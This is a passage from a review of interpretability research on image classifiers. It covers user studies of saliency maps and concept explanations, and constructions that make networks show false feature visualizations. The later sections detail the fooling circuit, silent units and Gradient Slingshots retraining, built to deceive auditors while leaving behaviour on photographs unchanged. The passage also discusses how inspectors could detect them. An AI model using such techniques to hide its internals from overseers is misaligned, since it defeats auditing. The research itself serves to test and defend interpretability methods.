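The maps also changed which features participants thought mattered to the network. Of the features listed by people with maps, 83.9 percent were things a map can mark, such as legs or an outline, compared with 54.6 percent for people without maps. A map cannot mark the brightness or contrast of a whole photograph, so it may draw attention away from such properties even when the network relies on them.

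In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) found that saliency maps made people worse at guessing which wrong label a classifier had given a photograph. Online workers saw a mislabelled photograph with its correct label and chose the classifier's label from five options. In one condition, they also saw five saliency maps, made with three methods. They were right 73 percent of the time with maps and 81 percent without. Most workers had taken part in both conditions, and the two sets of photographs differed, so Shen and Huang repeated the experiment with the same 200 photographs for two separate groups. The scores were 63 percent with maps and 73 percent without. In all, 150 workers took part.

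The high scores without maps show that people can do much of this task with ordinary knowledge. The four wrong options were random ImageNet labels, so the classifier's answer was often the only one that resembled the object. The classifier had confused similar-looking things in 112 of the 200 photographs in the second experiment, and on these the maps lowered participants' accuracy from 84 to 66 percent. A map can draw someone away from an obvious guess that is correct. People may also have struggled with five maps at once, which Shen and Huang list as a limitation.

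#### Three use cases

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, taught people with maps and then took the maps away. A map shown during the test could simply give away the classifier's answer. Participants studied five photographs, each with the classifier's answer and, in most groups, a saliency map. They then predicted its answer for seven new photographs, and went through this cycle three times. The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of a group that had studied the same photographs without maps:

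Utility = P(a person taught with maps predicts f(x)) / P(a person taught without maps predicts f(x))

where f(x) is the classifier's answer. A value of 1 means that the maps made no difference. The final score combines the values from all three rounds.

The researchers recruited 1,150 online participants and analysed data from about 240 in each of three experiments, around 30 per group. In one experiment, InceptionV1 distinguished huskies from wolves by whether the background was snow or grass. In another, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't tell apart by shape. The third used a ResNet-50 that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows accuracy in the third round.

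| Map shown during learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Eye-catching regions, whatever the classifier | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Plain gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| GradCAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Over the three rounds, GradCAM's utility was 1.34 for huskies and wolves, the best result in the study. For the leaves, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best, at 1.13. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. The control map, which marked eye-catching areas without using the classifier, never helped significantly, so the gains in the first two experiments did not come merely from having something extra to look at.

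Colin and colleagues think saliency maps failed for the foxes because the maps show which parts of an image the classifier uses but not what it detects there. If it uses the ears of both species, a participant still doesn't know whether pointed or rounded ears count as evidence for a kit fox. To test this, they measured how similar the marked regions of the two classes were, and found that the maps helped less when the regions were more similar. This fits their explanation, but they had only three datasets, which also differ in many other ways. The usual argument for feature visualizations and concept explanations is that they show what the classifier detects.

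### Judging whether the classifier is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared saliency maps with photographs. They showed 320 online participants an image, the label a ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Before each question, everyone read a definition of the label and saw three random training photographs of that class. Some groups also saw a map, and one group saw the three training photographs of the class most similar to the image according to the network's activations.

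| Shown with label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the main object, whatever the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the classifier as confident as possible. On ImageNet, the nearest photographs helped participants significantly more than GradCAM or a map of the main object did. A separate program made the object map without any information about the classifier's decision, yet the map did about as well as GradCAM. The information GradCAM uses about this particular classifier therefore gave participants no measurable benefit.

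These scores depend heavily on the mix of images. The network's label was right for a third of them. For another third, the network had made an ordinary mistake, and for the rest, the researchers had altered the pixels to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 percent, more than any group in the dog experiment. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each type occurs in the real datasets, participants' accuracy on ImageNet was 84.8 percent with the label and confidence alone and up to 88.8 percent with heatmaps. A rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence scored 80.8 percent. With the same weighting, participants in the dog experiment did best with the nearest photographs, scoring 82.9 percent, compared with 81.1 percent for the rule.

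Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, hid the labels so that people had to rely on the explanations. In the main task, participants saw explanations for four candidate labels and picked the one for the correct label, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The researchers tested GradCAM, BagNet, whose heatmaps add up directly to its decision, and two networks that compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are stored patches of training photographs. A prototype is close to a concept explanation because it explains a decision by the resemblance between two parts, such as a wing in the image and a wing in a training photograph.

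For bird photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, people chose the right explanation 71.2 percent of the time with GradCAM, 45.6 percent with BagNet, and 54.5 and 33.8 percent with the prototype networks ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. When the classifier was wrong, GradCAM's score fell to 26.4 percent, no better than guessing. Explanations therefore helped least with the classifier's mistakes, which users most need to notice. Each method had its own network and an interface adapted to it, so the scores allow only a rough comparison.

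The prototype networks' similarity scores may also differ from people's ratings of similarity. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the two was only 0.06. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people rate vague qualities inconsistently on fine-grained scales, and that the *HIVE* experiments hid the activation values that such networks use. These objections weaken the evidence from the correlation more than the evidence from the task in which people chose between four options.

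### Trust without accuracy

In another task, Kim and colleagues showed one explained prediction at a time and asked whether it was correct. Depending on the explanation method, people believed 66 to 76 percent of the correct predictions and 54 to 67 percent of the wrong ones. The researchers call this confirmation bias, a form of over-trust in which people rely on a system more than its accuracy justifies.

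The experiment doesn't show that the explanations caused this belief, because no group judged the predictions without the explanations. Kim and colleagues left that group out because participants couldn't see the labels either, so they would have had nothing to judge. In total, 950 people took part in 19 such studies, 50 in each. They valued the explanations even though these had often failed to help them. To choose a system without explanations over one with them, they wanted it to be 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

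Studies with a comparison group give better evidence about causes, and their results are mixed. Nguyen and colleagues found that people given explanations tended to accept the classifier's labels more often, except those who saw the map of the main object. When dog images had been altered to fool the network, adding a heatmap or similar photographs tended to make people agree with its wrong breed labels. Accepting more labels raises people's accuracy when most labels are right and lowers it when most are wrong, whether or not they understand the classifier any better.

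Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, found that saliency maps had no significant effect on people's trust in a model. They asked 1,058 online participants to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. Some also saw a fairly accurate model's guess, and some of these saw a saliency map too. The map came from that model, from a model trained to rely on the background, or from a random generator that marked areas near the edge of the picture. The three groups with maps saw the same predictions, so only the quality of the explanation varied.

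People were wrong by 10.0 years on average on their own and by 8.4 years when they saw the model's prediction. The error was 8.0 years when they also saw a good map, 8.5 with a map from the flawed model, and 8.7 with a random map. None of the maps made a significant difference compared with the prediction alone. The error was also 8.0 years in a version that gave the model a name, Pat, and a friendly picture. The researchers planned the study to detect differences of a year, so it might have missed a smaller benefit from the good map.

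Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close a person's guess was to the model's. The random maps, some of which marked a wall behind the photographed person's head, didn't significantly reduce trust. Participants rated the good maps 5.37 out of 7 for how understandable and reasonable they seemed, and the random ones 4.71. One participant noticed that the map located the face poorly but still accepted the model's predictions because the ages sounded about right. People probably judged the model mainly by its answers, so the maps had little influence in either direction.

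### Finding a flaw

A classifier's answers don't always reveal its flaws. It can learn a spurious cue, a feature that appears with a label in the training images but has nothing to do with it, such as a hospital's tag on X-rays of children's hands. It will then do well until the cue disappears.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the classifier's labels and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend selling the classifier. They firmly rejected classifiers that gave wrong labels, citing the labels as their reason. They were less firm about a classifier that relied on the background, which got a median rating of 2 or 3, depending on the type of map, compared with 3 or 4 for a normal classifier.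 Most participants noticed that the maps marked unexpected places, but some recommended the classifier anyway.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They planted cues in training images and measured how far each model relied on them with

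spurious score = P( f(x with the cue) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

where j is the label that goes with the cue. This is the probability that adding the cue changes the model's answer to j. Models with a score above 0.85 counted as flawed and those below 0.1 as normal. The 200 participants rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, and the researchers warned half of them about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

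| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The influential training images are those that a program ranks as mattering most to a given prediction.

Without a warning, people given any of the explanations were less willing to recommend the flawed model than people given no explanation, but their median rating was the undecided 3. After a warning, only those with TCAV rejected it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only the concept method was effective, and only when people already knew about the cue. The medians show a smaller advantage for TCAV than this suggests, because warned participants with TCAV also rated the normal model lower than those with SmoothGrad did.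 The gap between the two models was one point with either method, so TCAV may have made people more sceptical in general. Been Kim, one of the inventors of TCAV, is an author of both flaw-finding studies, although the results for unknown cues are unfavourable to her method.

The researchers also tested the explanations without participants. When they explicitly tested for each cue, TCAV detected a hospital tag or a striped pattern, but not a blurred background. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, it gave similar results for the normal and flawed models. TCAV can only test concepts that someone thinks to ask about. Saliency maps don't require the user to name a concept, but the user has to look at images that contain the cue. The maps also marked the tag even when the model did not rely on it.

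Maps did help people in the husky and wolf task, where the cue filled the background of the photographs participants studied. Participants also had to learn a rule that predicted the classifier's answers, and did not have to decide whether to recommend the classifier. A person might therefore learn from the maps that a classifier relies on snow and still not know how seriously to take this.

#### Other tests of concept explanations

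There is less evidence on concept explanations than on saliency maps, and it doesn't clearly favour concept explanations. Colin and colleagues describe an experiment with a synthetic dataset whose makers knew exactly which properties biased the classifier. Neither concept explanations nor pairs of altered images helped people identify these properties better than they could without explanations.

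Other researchers build the concepts into the network. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for nameable properties and then uses those scores to choose a label. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) includes six sessions in which computer science graduate students marked concepts as spurious, using two image datasets and two types of model. Users choose from a list of the model's own concepts, so they don't have to think of the right one themselves, as they would with TCAV. But the names have to be accurate, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which the concepts that such models learned did not match the real-world properties they were named after.

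### Do photographs win here too?

In the forced-choice task, natural exemplars helped people understand units better than synthetic images did in almost every comparison. Real photographs are also sometimes the most helpful way to explain a network's decisions. They worked best on ImageNet in Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment, and again in a test with 11 machine-learning researchers, though the groups were very small. The six researchers who used photographs were 76.7 percent accurate, and the five who used GradCAM were 68.0 percent accurate. For dog breeds, photographs reduced accuracy when the test included images altered to fool the network, because the nearest photographs of the wrong breed often looked almost the same as the dog in the image.

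The influential training images in Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study were also real photographs, and people who saw them gave the normal and the flawed model the same rating. In the *HIVE* experiments, patches of real photographs did worse than GradCAM's heatmaps on birds. Photographs seem to help when a person can solve the task by comparing pictures. For example, if the classifier labels a bird a bee-eater and the bee-eaters in the training set look quite different, the label is probably wrong. The person learns something about the bird from this comparison, but hardly anything about how the classifier reached its decision. Matching photographs in the forced-choice task for units has the same weakness.

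### Automatic scores and human results

Researchers often evaluate saliency maps without asking anyone to use them. One type of metric measures whether the map marks the object, usually by comparing the map with a box a person drew around the object. Another, called faithfulness, measures how far the classifier's score falls when the marked pixels are deleted.

Neither type of score predicted well how much the maps helped people. Nguyen and colleagues compared three scores of the first type with participants' accuracy on each image. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for GradCAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for the other combinations of map and dataset. The study only guaranteed two participants for each image and explanation, too few to estimate an image's difficulty precisely, so the true correlations could be higher. Kim and colleagues also found correlations near zero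 between scores of this type and people's confidence in the classifier. Colin and colleagues found that faithfulness was at best weakly related to usefulness, and that some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful.

For units, by contrast, the machine interpretability score predicted people's results well, probably because it imitates what participants do. A faithfulness score measures how the map relates to the network and leaves out the person. Colin and colleagues' measure of how similar the marked regions look did track usefulness, and it also estimates what a person can see.

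A saliency map shouldn't always mark the object. If a classifier detects wolves by the snow, an accurate map should mark the snow, and would score low on a test that rewards marking the object. But a faithful map is no use to someone who can't read it, so a developer needs evidence both that the map is faithful to the network and that people can use it.

### From decisions to units

People know much more about what a classifier is likely to decide than about what a single unit responds to. Anyone can guess that a classifier will probably call a terrier a terrier, and Shen and Huang's participants identified the incorrect label a classifier had chosen 81 percent of the time without any explanation. People have no such expectations about a unit in the middle of InceptionV1, and without reference images they were close to chance. An explanation of a unit therefore has more to add, so the poor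 results for saliency maps don't imply that feature visualizations will fail in the forced-choice task. Success in that task also doesn't imply that a person could use a unit's feature visualization to predict a decision, which depends on thousands of units.

Fel and colleagues' version of the covering task comes closest to connecting the two, because each of its units stood for a class. But people did not have to say which class the network would choose or whether it was right. In Colin, Oliver and Serre's study, which combined the "what" of feature visualizations with the "where" of maps, people had to say only where a feature would be active. How this combination affects people's predictions of whole decisions is still unknown.

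Experiments on units would also benefit from the type of control used in the decision studies, where Chu and colleagues showed random maps and Nguyen and colleagues showed a map that ignored the classifier. Most experiments on units compare references with no references at all. If participants did better than chance with another unit's feature visualization, part of the apparent benefit would come from the photographs or from general habits of matching. Such a control is needed even when participants are confident in their answers, since people who saw random maps also found them fairly reasonable.

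## Networks built to show a false visualization

The experiments with people used unmodified networks, in which the same weights process photographs and optimized images. A unit's visualization could therefore plausibly reflect how it responds to photographs, but Geirhos and colleagues showed that this isn't guaranteed. They altered two image classifiers so that units had false visualizations while the networks labelled photographs almost exactly as before. They added a fooling circuit to InceptionV1 that treats photographs and optimized images differently. In ResNet-50, they added silent units, which never activate on the training images.

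Researchers had already manipulated other kinds of explanation. Some had altered networks to produce misleading saliency maps, and others had built classifiers whose bias did not show up in explanations from LIME and SHAP, two methods that explain a decision by feeding the classifier many altered versions of an input. The circuit built by Geirhos and colleagues was inspired by the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected a laboratory test and cut emissions only while the test ran.

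### The fooling circuit

The circuit has six units, labelled A to F. F is the unit to be disguised, such as a feather detector, and D is the unit whose visualization will be shown instead, such as a donut detector. E takes in the image and outputs 1 if it is natural and 0 if it comes from activation maximization. B and C are gates that block either D or F, depending on E's output. A adds the gates' outputs and replaces F in the network.

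If x is the activation of D, y the activation of F, z the output of the detector and k a large constant, A outputs

N(x, y, z) = max(0, x − kz) + max(0, y + kz − k)

The first term is gate B and the second is gate C. Suppose k = 10, and a photograph of a bird activates the donut detector at 0.5 and the feather detector at 6. The detector outputs 1, so

N = max(0, 0.5 − 10) + max(0, 6 + 10 − 10) = 0 + 6 = 6

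A has the same activation as the feather detector. Now suppose an image from the optimization activates the donut detector at 8 and the feather detector at 1. The detector outputs 0, so

N = max(0, 8 − 0) + max(0, 1 + 0 − 10) = 8 + 0 = 8

and A has the same activation as the donut detector.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that this works whenever x and y are not negative and k is at least as large as both, though k only has to exceed x on photographs and y during optimization. If k were 4 and a photograph activated the donut detector at 7, gate B would let 3 through and A's activation would be 3 too high. During optimization, x can be any size, because gate B then subtracts nothing. The raw scores of class units can be negative, but adding the same constant to all of them fixes this without changing the network's probabilities.

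A's visualization matches D's because activation maximization starts from noise, which the detector labels 0. This sets gate C to zero, and small changes to the image leave it there, so the feather detector contributes nothing to the gradient. The image therefore changes exactly as it would if the search were optimizing the donut detector. The next image still looks nothing like a photograph, so C stays at zero at every step, and the search ends where a search for D would have.

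The detector therefore has to classify every intermediate image correctly, as well as the final one. Its output also has to be exactly 0 or 1, as the proof assumes. With k = 10, an output of 0.5 would subtract 5 from both activations, and A would match neither unit.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove more generally that, for any optimization procedure whose images never overlap with natural ones, some neural network matches D on all the optimized images and F on all the natural images. The proof doesn't specify how large the detector must be, but a very small one was enough in their experiment.

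### Telling photographs from optimized images

To train the detector, Geirhos and colleagues ran activation maximization 35 times for each of InceptionV1's 1,000 class units. They saved 15 images from each run, spaced so that the early steps, when the image changes most, were well represented. This produced 525,000 synthetic images. They kept a tenth for testing, all from units they had not used for training, and combined the rest with the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set.

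The detector is a network with six convolutional layers of 16 channels each. It has roughly 30,000 weights, compared with 6.8 million in InceptionV1. On the test images, it correctly classified 99.66 percent of the photographs and 99.31 percent of the synthetic images, for an overall accuracy of 99.49 percent.

The task is easy because an optimized image does not resemble a photograph at any stage. It begins as noise and develops into repeated, oversaturated patterns, so the detector can rely on differences in texture and colour without recognizing any objects.

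### The pictures the circuit can show

In one experiment, Geirhos and colleagues added the circuit to all of InceptionV1's class units at once. For each unit, D was the class unit 100 places away in the list of classes, so each unit's visualization showed a different class from its own. This version needs no invented picture because every D is already part of the network.

In another, they built D themselves to show a picture of their choice. D was a single 224×224 convolutional filter, as large as the whole input image, with the picture's pixel values as its weights. Because the image that most activates a first-layer unit is its own pattern of weights, activation maximization reproduces the picture. They used the *Mona Lisa*, Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* and a photograph of terrier puppies. The results were recognizable but distorted by the random shifts, rotations and scaling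 of the visualization method. Geirhos and colleagues stopped the optimization early because running it longer gave similar but oversaturated pictures.

### Silent units

Optimized images usually activate units much more strongly than any photograph, by about tenfold in Borowski and colleagues' experiment. Geirhos and colleagues used this gap to build a second manipulation that needs no detector.

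They chose a layer of ResNet-50 with 512 units and added to each unit's output the output of an extra unit:

new activation = y + Δy, where Δy = max(0, Conv(v, Θ′) + b)

Here y is the original activation, v is the input from the layer below, and Conv(v, Θ′) is the sum of that input weighted by the extra unit's weights Θ′. The researchers measured how large this sum becomes on natural images and chose a negative constant b that keeps the extra unit at zero for all of them.

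Suppose the weighted sum never exceeds 20 on a photograph, and b is −20. A photograph that reaches 15 gives Δy = max(0, 15 − 20) = 0, so the original activation is unchanged. An optimized image might push the sum to 200, which gives Δy = 180. If the original activation is then 40, the extra unit supplies 180 of the total 220 and largely determines how the image changes next.

The optimization must first reach the region where the extra unit becomes active. As long as Δy is zero, its gradient is zero too, so the computer gets no signal to raise it. Geirhos and colleagues solved this by mixing two sets of weights:

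Θ′ = αΘ + βΘ⊥

Θ is the original unit's set of weights. Θ⊥ is orthogonal to it, meaning that the products of corresponding weights add up to zero, so Θ⊥ picks out a pattern that the original unit does not respond to. α and β set the proportions of Θ and Θ⊥ in Θ′. At first, the optimization raises only the original activation. Because Θ′ contains some of Θ, this also raises the extra unit's weighted sum until it passes the threshold. From then on, the pattern from Θ⊥ increasingly shapes the picture.

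After this change, all 512 units of the layer had nearly identical visualizations, which resembled the picture of the layer's first unit. A viewer would conclude that the units all do the same thing, although they still respond differently to photographs.

### Behaviour on photographs

A false visualization is easy to produce if the network's other behaviour is allowed to change, so the demonstration depends on how well the altered networks preserve that behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues compared the accuracy of the original and altered networks on ImageNet, and the networks' answers on two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the same classes, on which standard classifiers are 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate. NINCO contains only photographs of objects that belong to none of the classes.

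| Test | InceptionV1 with fooling circuit | ResNet-50 with silent units |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-1 accuracy | 69.146% → 68.744% | unchanged |
| ImageNet, top-5 accuracy | 88.858% → 88.330% | unchanged |
| ImageNet-V2, same answer as before | 9,952 of 10,000 (99.52%) | 10,000 of 10,000 |
| NINCO, same answer as before | 5,797 of 5,878 (98.62%) | 5,878 of 5,878 |

Top-1 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct label is the network's first choice, and top-5 accuracy if it is among the first five.

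The loss of 0.4 points amounts to about 200 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and probably comes from the detector. If the detector mistakes a photograph for an optimized image, the gates open the wrong way, and every class unit gives the score of the class 100 places away. This also changes the network's answer, so the share of changed answers shows how often the detector is wrong. That share is 0.48 percent on ImageNet-V2 and 1.38 percent on NINCO, about four times the detector's error rate on the photographs it was tested on. The detector evidently gets worse as photographs become less familiar. It might do worse still on drawings, X-rays or screenshots, which Geirhos and colleagues did not test.

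Identical labels are fairly weak evidence that a change in the middle of a network has no other effect, since a small internal change might not affect the label. The evidence for the silent units is stronger in these tests. If an extra unit outputs exactly zero for a photograph, the layer's activations for that photograph are exactly the same as before, so nothing later in the network can differ.

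Both constructions change behaviour on some inputs, as any construction must, because the visualization depends on how the unit responds to the images that the optimization produces. Geirhos and colleagues moved the change to images that nobody would normally show the classifier, and their definition of unreliability excludes changes on such images.

### Robust networks and other settings

Adversarially robust training makes ResNet-50's synthetic images more helpful to people, and it might have closed the gap that both methods exploit. Robustness is also linked to a limit on how quickly a unit's activation can change with the image, and in theory such a limit makes visualizations more informative. Geirhos and colleagues therefore tried to fool the visualizations of a robust ResNet-50 as well.

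The fooling circuit transferred to the robust network almost unchanged. Its detector, trained on images from InceptionV1, distinguished the robust network's visualizations from photographs with 99.19 percent accuracy without retraining. Geirhos and colleagues regarded this as sufficient evidence of transfer, because the circuit works whenever the detector does.

The silent units needed an adjustment in the robust network because optimized images and photographs produced more similar activations, and some photographs activated a unit slightly more strongly than its visualization did. For some units, the optimization could therefore not have reached a threshold set above the activations on all photographs. The researchers based the threshold on the 99th percentile of these activations instead of the maximum. The visualizations again became nearly identical, but the extra units were no longer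 strictly silent, and the network's accuracy fell from 63.924 to 63.784 percent. Robust training thus made this manipulation slightly more disruptive to the network but did not prevent it.

The silent-unit method also worked in an earlier layer, in more than one layer at once, and when the optimization started from a photograph instead of noise. Starting from a photograph would be harder for the fooling circuit. The detector should label the photograph as natural, so the first steps would raise the activation of the true unit F. The circuit would begin steering the optimization toward the false visualization only after the image had changed enough that the detector no longer labeled it natural. The proof for the circuit doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the optimization never passes through a natural image.

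In another test, Geirhos and colleagues kept the detector fixed and changed the visualization method. When they switched off the random shifts, rotations and rescaling, the visualizations looked substantially different, but the detector recognized them just as accurately.

This test is fairly easy for the detector because, without the random transformations, optimized images contain more fine-grained noise and look even less like photographs. A harder test would use a method with a strong learned prior, whose images can look almost real. The detector would then have to separate realistic synthetic images from unusual photographs such as those in NINCO, on which it already makes more mistakes.

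### Visible changes to the network

Anyone who can make a feature visualization has access to the network's weights, and so can also look for added parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) argue in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* that an inspector would easily find such parts, especially in a well-known design such as InceptionV1 or ResNet-50. Their own method retrains the network without changing its structure. They expect the fooling circuit to reproduce a chosen picture more exactly than their method does, because a dedicated unit can store the whole picture.

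The objection is strongest for the *Mona Lisa* version. The filter that stores the painting applies directly to the pixels, so an inspector could display its weights and see the painting. The version with exchanged class units has no such filter, but it still needs a second small network attached to the input and two gates for every class. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge another weakness. Only unit A has a false picture, so an inspector who visualizes F finds the original.

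Silent units could be harder to identify as a manipulation because ordinary networks also contain some. Geirhos and colleagues counted the channels that never activated on any photograph in ImageNet's training set. They found 156 in an unaltered ResNet-50 (0.69 percent of its channels), 433 in the deeper ResNet-152, and none in InceptionV1. In ResNet-50, the visualizations of silent channels looked no different from those of active ones, so a visualization cannot establish that a unit helps classify photographs. Still, the manipulated network has 512 silent channels in a single added block rather than a few scattered throughout, and an inspector who ran a set of photographs through it would notice the difference.

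The objection thus limits how useful the two constructions would be for deceiving someone, but the proof doesn't depend on secrecy. The altered InceptionV1 is still a neural network, and activation maximization produces the exchanged pictures for it. Someone could design a network with a similar structure without meaning to deceive anyone, for example by adding a component that handles unusual images separately.

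### Changes to the visualization method

Another objection is that users of the visualizations can adapt. Geirhos and colleagues agree that a particular trick is easy to detect once the user knows about it. For silent units, they suggest raising the activation only to a chosen limit instead of maximizing it. If the limit lies within the range that photographs produce, the silent units should hardly contribute.

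When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimization at the activation level of photographs, however, the images showed hardly anything meaningful. Limiting the activation may therefore defeat the silent units only by making the images useless. A better method for making images at moderate activations might avoid this, but the manipulator could adapt to it. Geirhos and colleagues expect a contest like the one over adversarial examples, in which researchers have repeatedly broken defences that worked against a fixed attack.

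In the proof, the optimization procedure is chosen first and the network is then built to fool it, so the proof doesn't establish that one network can fool every procedure. An inspector usually receives a finished network and can choose the procedure afterwards. A manipulator could try to fool procedures chosen later by training the detector to treat everything except photographs as synthetic. The test with the random transformations switched off shows that the existing detector already works on some methods it was not trained on.

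A simpler check is to compare a unit's visualization with its natural exemplars, the photographs that activate it most strongly. In the InceptionV1 with exchanged visualizations, these photographs still show the unit's true class, so they don't match the visualization. Bareeva and colleagues recommend the same comparison for networks altered by retraining. Geirhos and colleagues describe a version of the silent units for which this check would fail. Its threshold is low enough for the extra units to become active on, say, the top 5 percent of photographs, so the natural exemplars would be misleading too. But this version would change the unit's activation for one photograph in 20, and Geirhos and colleagues give no figures for its effect on accuracy.

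### Who would build such a network

Geirhos and colleagues concede that their constructions assume bad intent and that people develop most models with good intent. They imagine a developer who wants to keep a profitable bias in a model and hide it from an auditor. They give no example of anyone who has done this to a feature visualization. They argue that a method's reliability shouldn't depend on the good intentions of whoever built the network.

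Their argument is reasonable for an auditor, who can't assume the developer is honest. It is less convincing for a researcher who trained the network or downloaded a well-known one from a trusted source. That researcher has no reason to suspect a fooling circuit, but needs to know whether ordinary training can accidentally produce a unit whose visualization doesn't match its behaviour.

### What a counterexample proves

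The two altered networks show that a unit's feature visualization does not always reveal what the unit responds to in photographs. Anyone who interprets a visualization this way therefore needs a further reason to believe that the network responds to optimized images and photographs in similar ways. On their conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network and generate hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

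Counterexamples built by hand can't show how often ordinary networks have misleading visualizations. A complete fooling circuit is very unlikely to arise by chance, because training on photographs doesn't favor a detector for optimized images. But the two conditions that the constructions exploit also exist in ordinary networks. Activation maximization produces images unlike anything in the training set, and it raises activations far beyond the range that photographs produce. Training affects a unit's response to such images only indirectly, through the weights that the unit also uses for photographs.

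The forced-choice experiments are evidence that this indirect connection exists in unaltered networks. People shown synthetic references did much better than chance, at least for photographs at the extremes of activation.

But this evidence applies only to the network that people saw, not to other networks that behave the same way on photographs. Suppose someone repeated the experiment on the class units of the InceptionV1 with exchanged pictures. Participants with natural references should do as well as with the original network, because the photographs that activate each unit would be almost the same. Participants with synthetic references would see pictures of the wrong class and would probably do little better than chance on most units. Yet the two networks give the same label to more than 99 percent of the photographs in ImageNet-V2, so comparing their labels would hardly reveal which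 one has the false pictures.

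## Networks retrained to show a false visualization

The fooling circuit and the silent units added parts that an inspector could find. A manipulator can avoid this by changing only the weights, which keeps the layers and the number of units the same. Every training run produces different weights, so unfamiliar values are not evidence of tampering.

Two research groups have retrained networks to show false visualizations. Bareeva and colleagues replaced a single unit's feature visualization with a picture of their choice. A group based mainly in Montreal first changed which photographs activate a unit most, and later changed the photographs and the synthetic images together.

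### Why retraining can change the picture and little else

Training on photographs barely constrains how a unit responds to other images, and activation maximization searches almost entirely among those other images. Someone who changes the unit's responses along the search path, without changing its responses to photographs, can therefore choose the image the search produces.

Bareeva and colleagues illustrated this with a toy network whose inputs are points on a plane. All the training points lay within 5 units of the centre, while the search started about 25 units away and the chosen end point was about 22 units away. Retraining left the network's output for the training points largely unchanged but created a smooth hill in the distant region, with its top at the chosen point. A search that started on the hill's slope climbed to the top.

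They also proved that the search must reach the chosen image if the unit has exactly this kind of hill and the search starts on it. Each step covers a fixed share of the remaining distance, so if the share is a tenth, about 1 percent of the distance is left after 44 steps. The manipulator has to know roughly where the search will start, which is easy because the standard software starts from noise with an average of zero. The proof covers only plain gradient ascent, without the random shifts and rotations that most visualization methods use. A real network can also only approximate the ideal hill, so experiments are needed to show whether the manipulation works in practice.

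### Gradient Slingshots

Bareeva and colleagues tested their method, Gradient Slingshots, on the class units of five classifiers, from a small network for handwritten digits to a large vision transformer. The table shows each network's accuracy and how closely the visualization resembled the chosen picture, before and after the manipulation. A separate CLIP network scores the resemblance, with 1 for identical images, and the scores are comparable only within a row.

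| Network | Unit and chosen picture | Accuracy | Resemblance to chosen picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network, digits | zero, shown as a cross | 99.67% → 98.98% | 0.88 → 0.93 |
| VGG-9, small photographs | cat, shown as the word "fake" | 86.33% → 85.15% | 0.74 → 0.78 |
| ResNet-18, small photographs | gondola, shown as a combine harvester | 71.89% → 71.40% | 0.64 → 0.75 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | wolf spider, shown as a Dalmatian | 76.13% → 75.13% | 0.53 → 0.69 |
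| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | broccoli, shown as sea lions | 76.97% → 76.06% | 0.51 → 0.50 |

The first two networks reproduced the chosen picture almost exactly. ResNet-50 produced a Dalmatian's eyes and fur and the green of the tennis ball the dog was holding, but arranged them differently. The vision transformer's picture came no closer to the chosen photograph by this measure. It showed a rocky scene with shapes like sea lions, and its resemblance to the word "broccoli" fell slightly, from 0.28 to 0.25. Hiding what a unit responds to is therefore easier than making its visualization show a particular image. Programs did all the scoring, and no participants judged what the pictures showed.

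To check that the unit still detected its class, the researchers measured the probability that a random photograph of the class activates it more than a random photograph of something else. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For the wolf-spider unit, the value was 1.00 before and after retraining. This is good evidence that the unit still detects wolf spiders, but it doesn't show how the unit now responds to photographs without one.

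The manipulation also worked on units other than the wolf-spider unit. Bareeva and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 to show the Dalmatian picture for each of its first ten class units in turn. Accuracy stayed between 75.2 and 75.6 percent, and the visualizations' resemblance to the picture rose to between 0.65 and 0.72. When only the wolf-spider unit was the target, the other units' visualizations hardly changed. The hammerhead-shark unit may be an exception, since its visualizations resembled an original one less after the manipulation (0.82, compared with 0.95 before).

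#### What limits the manipulation

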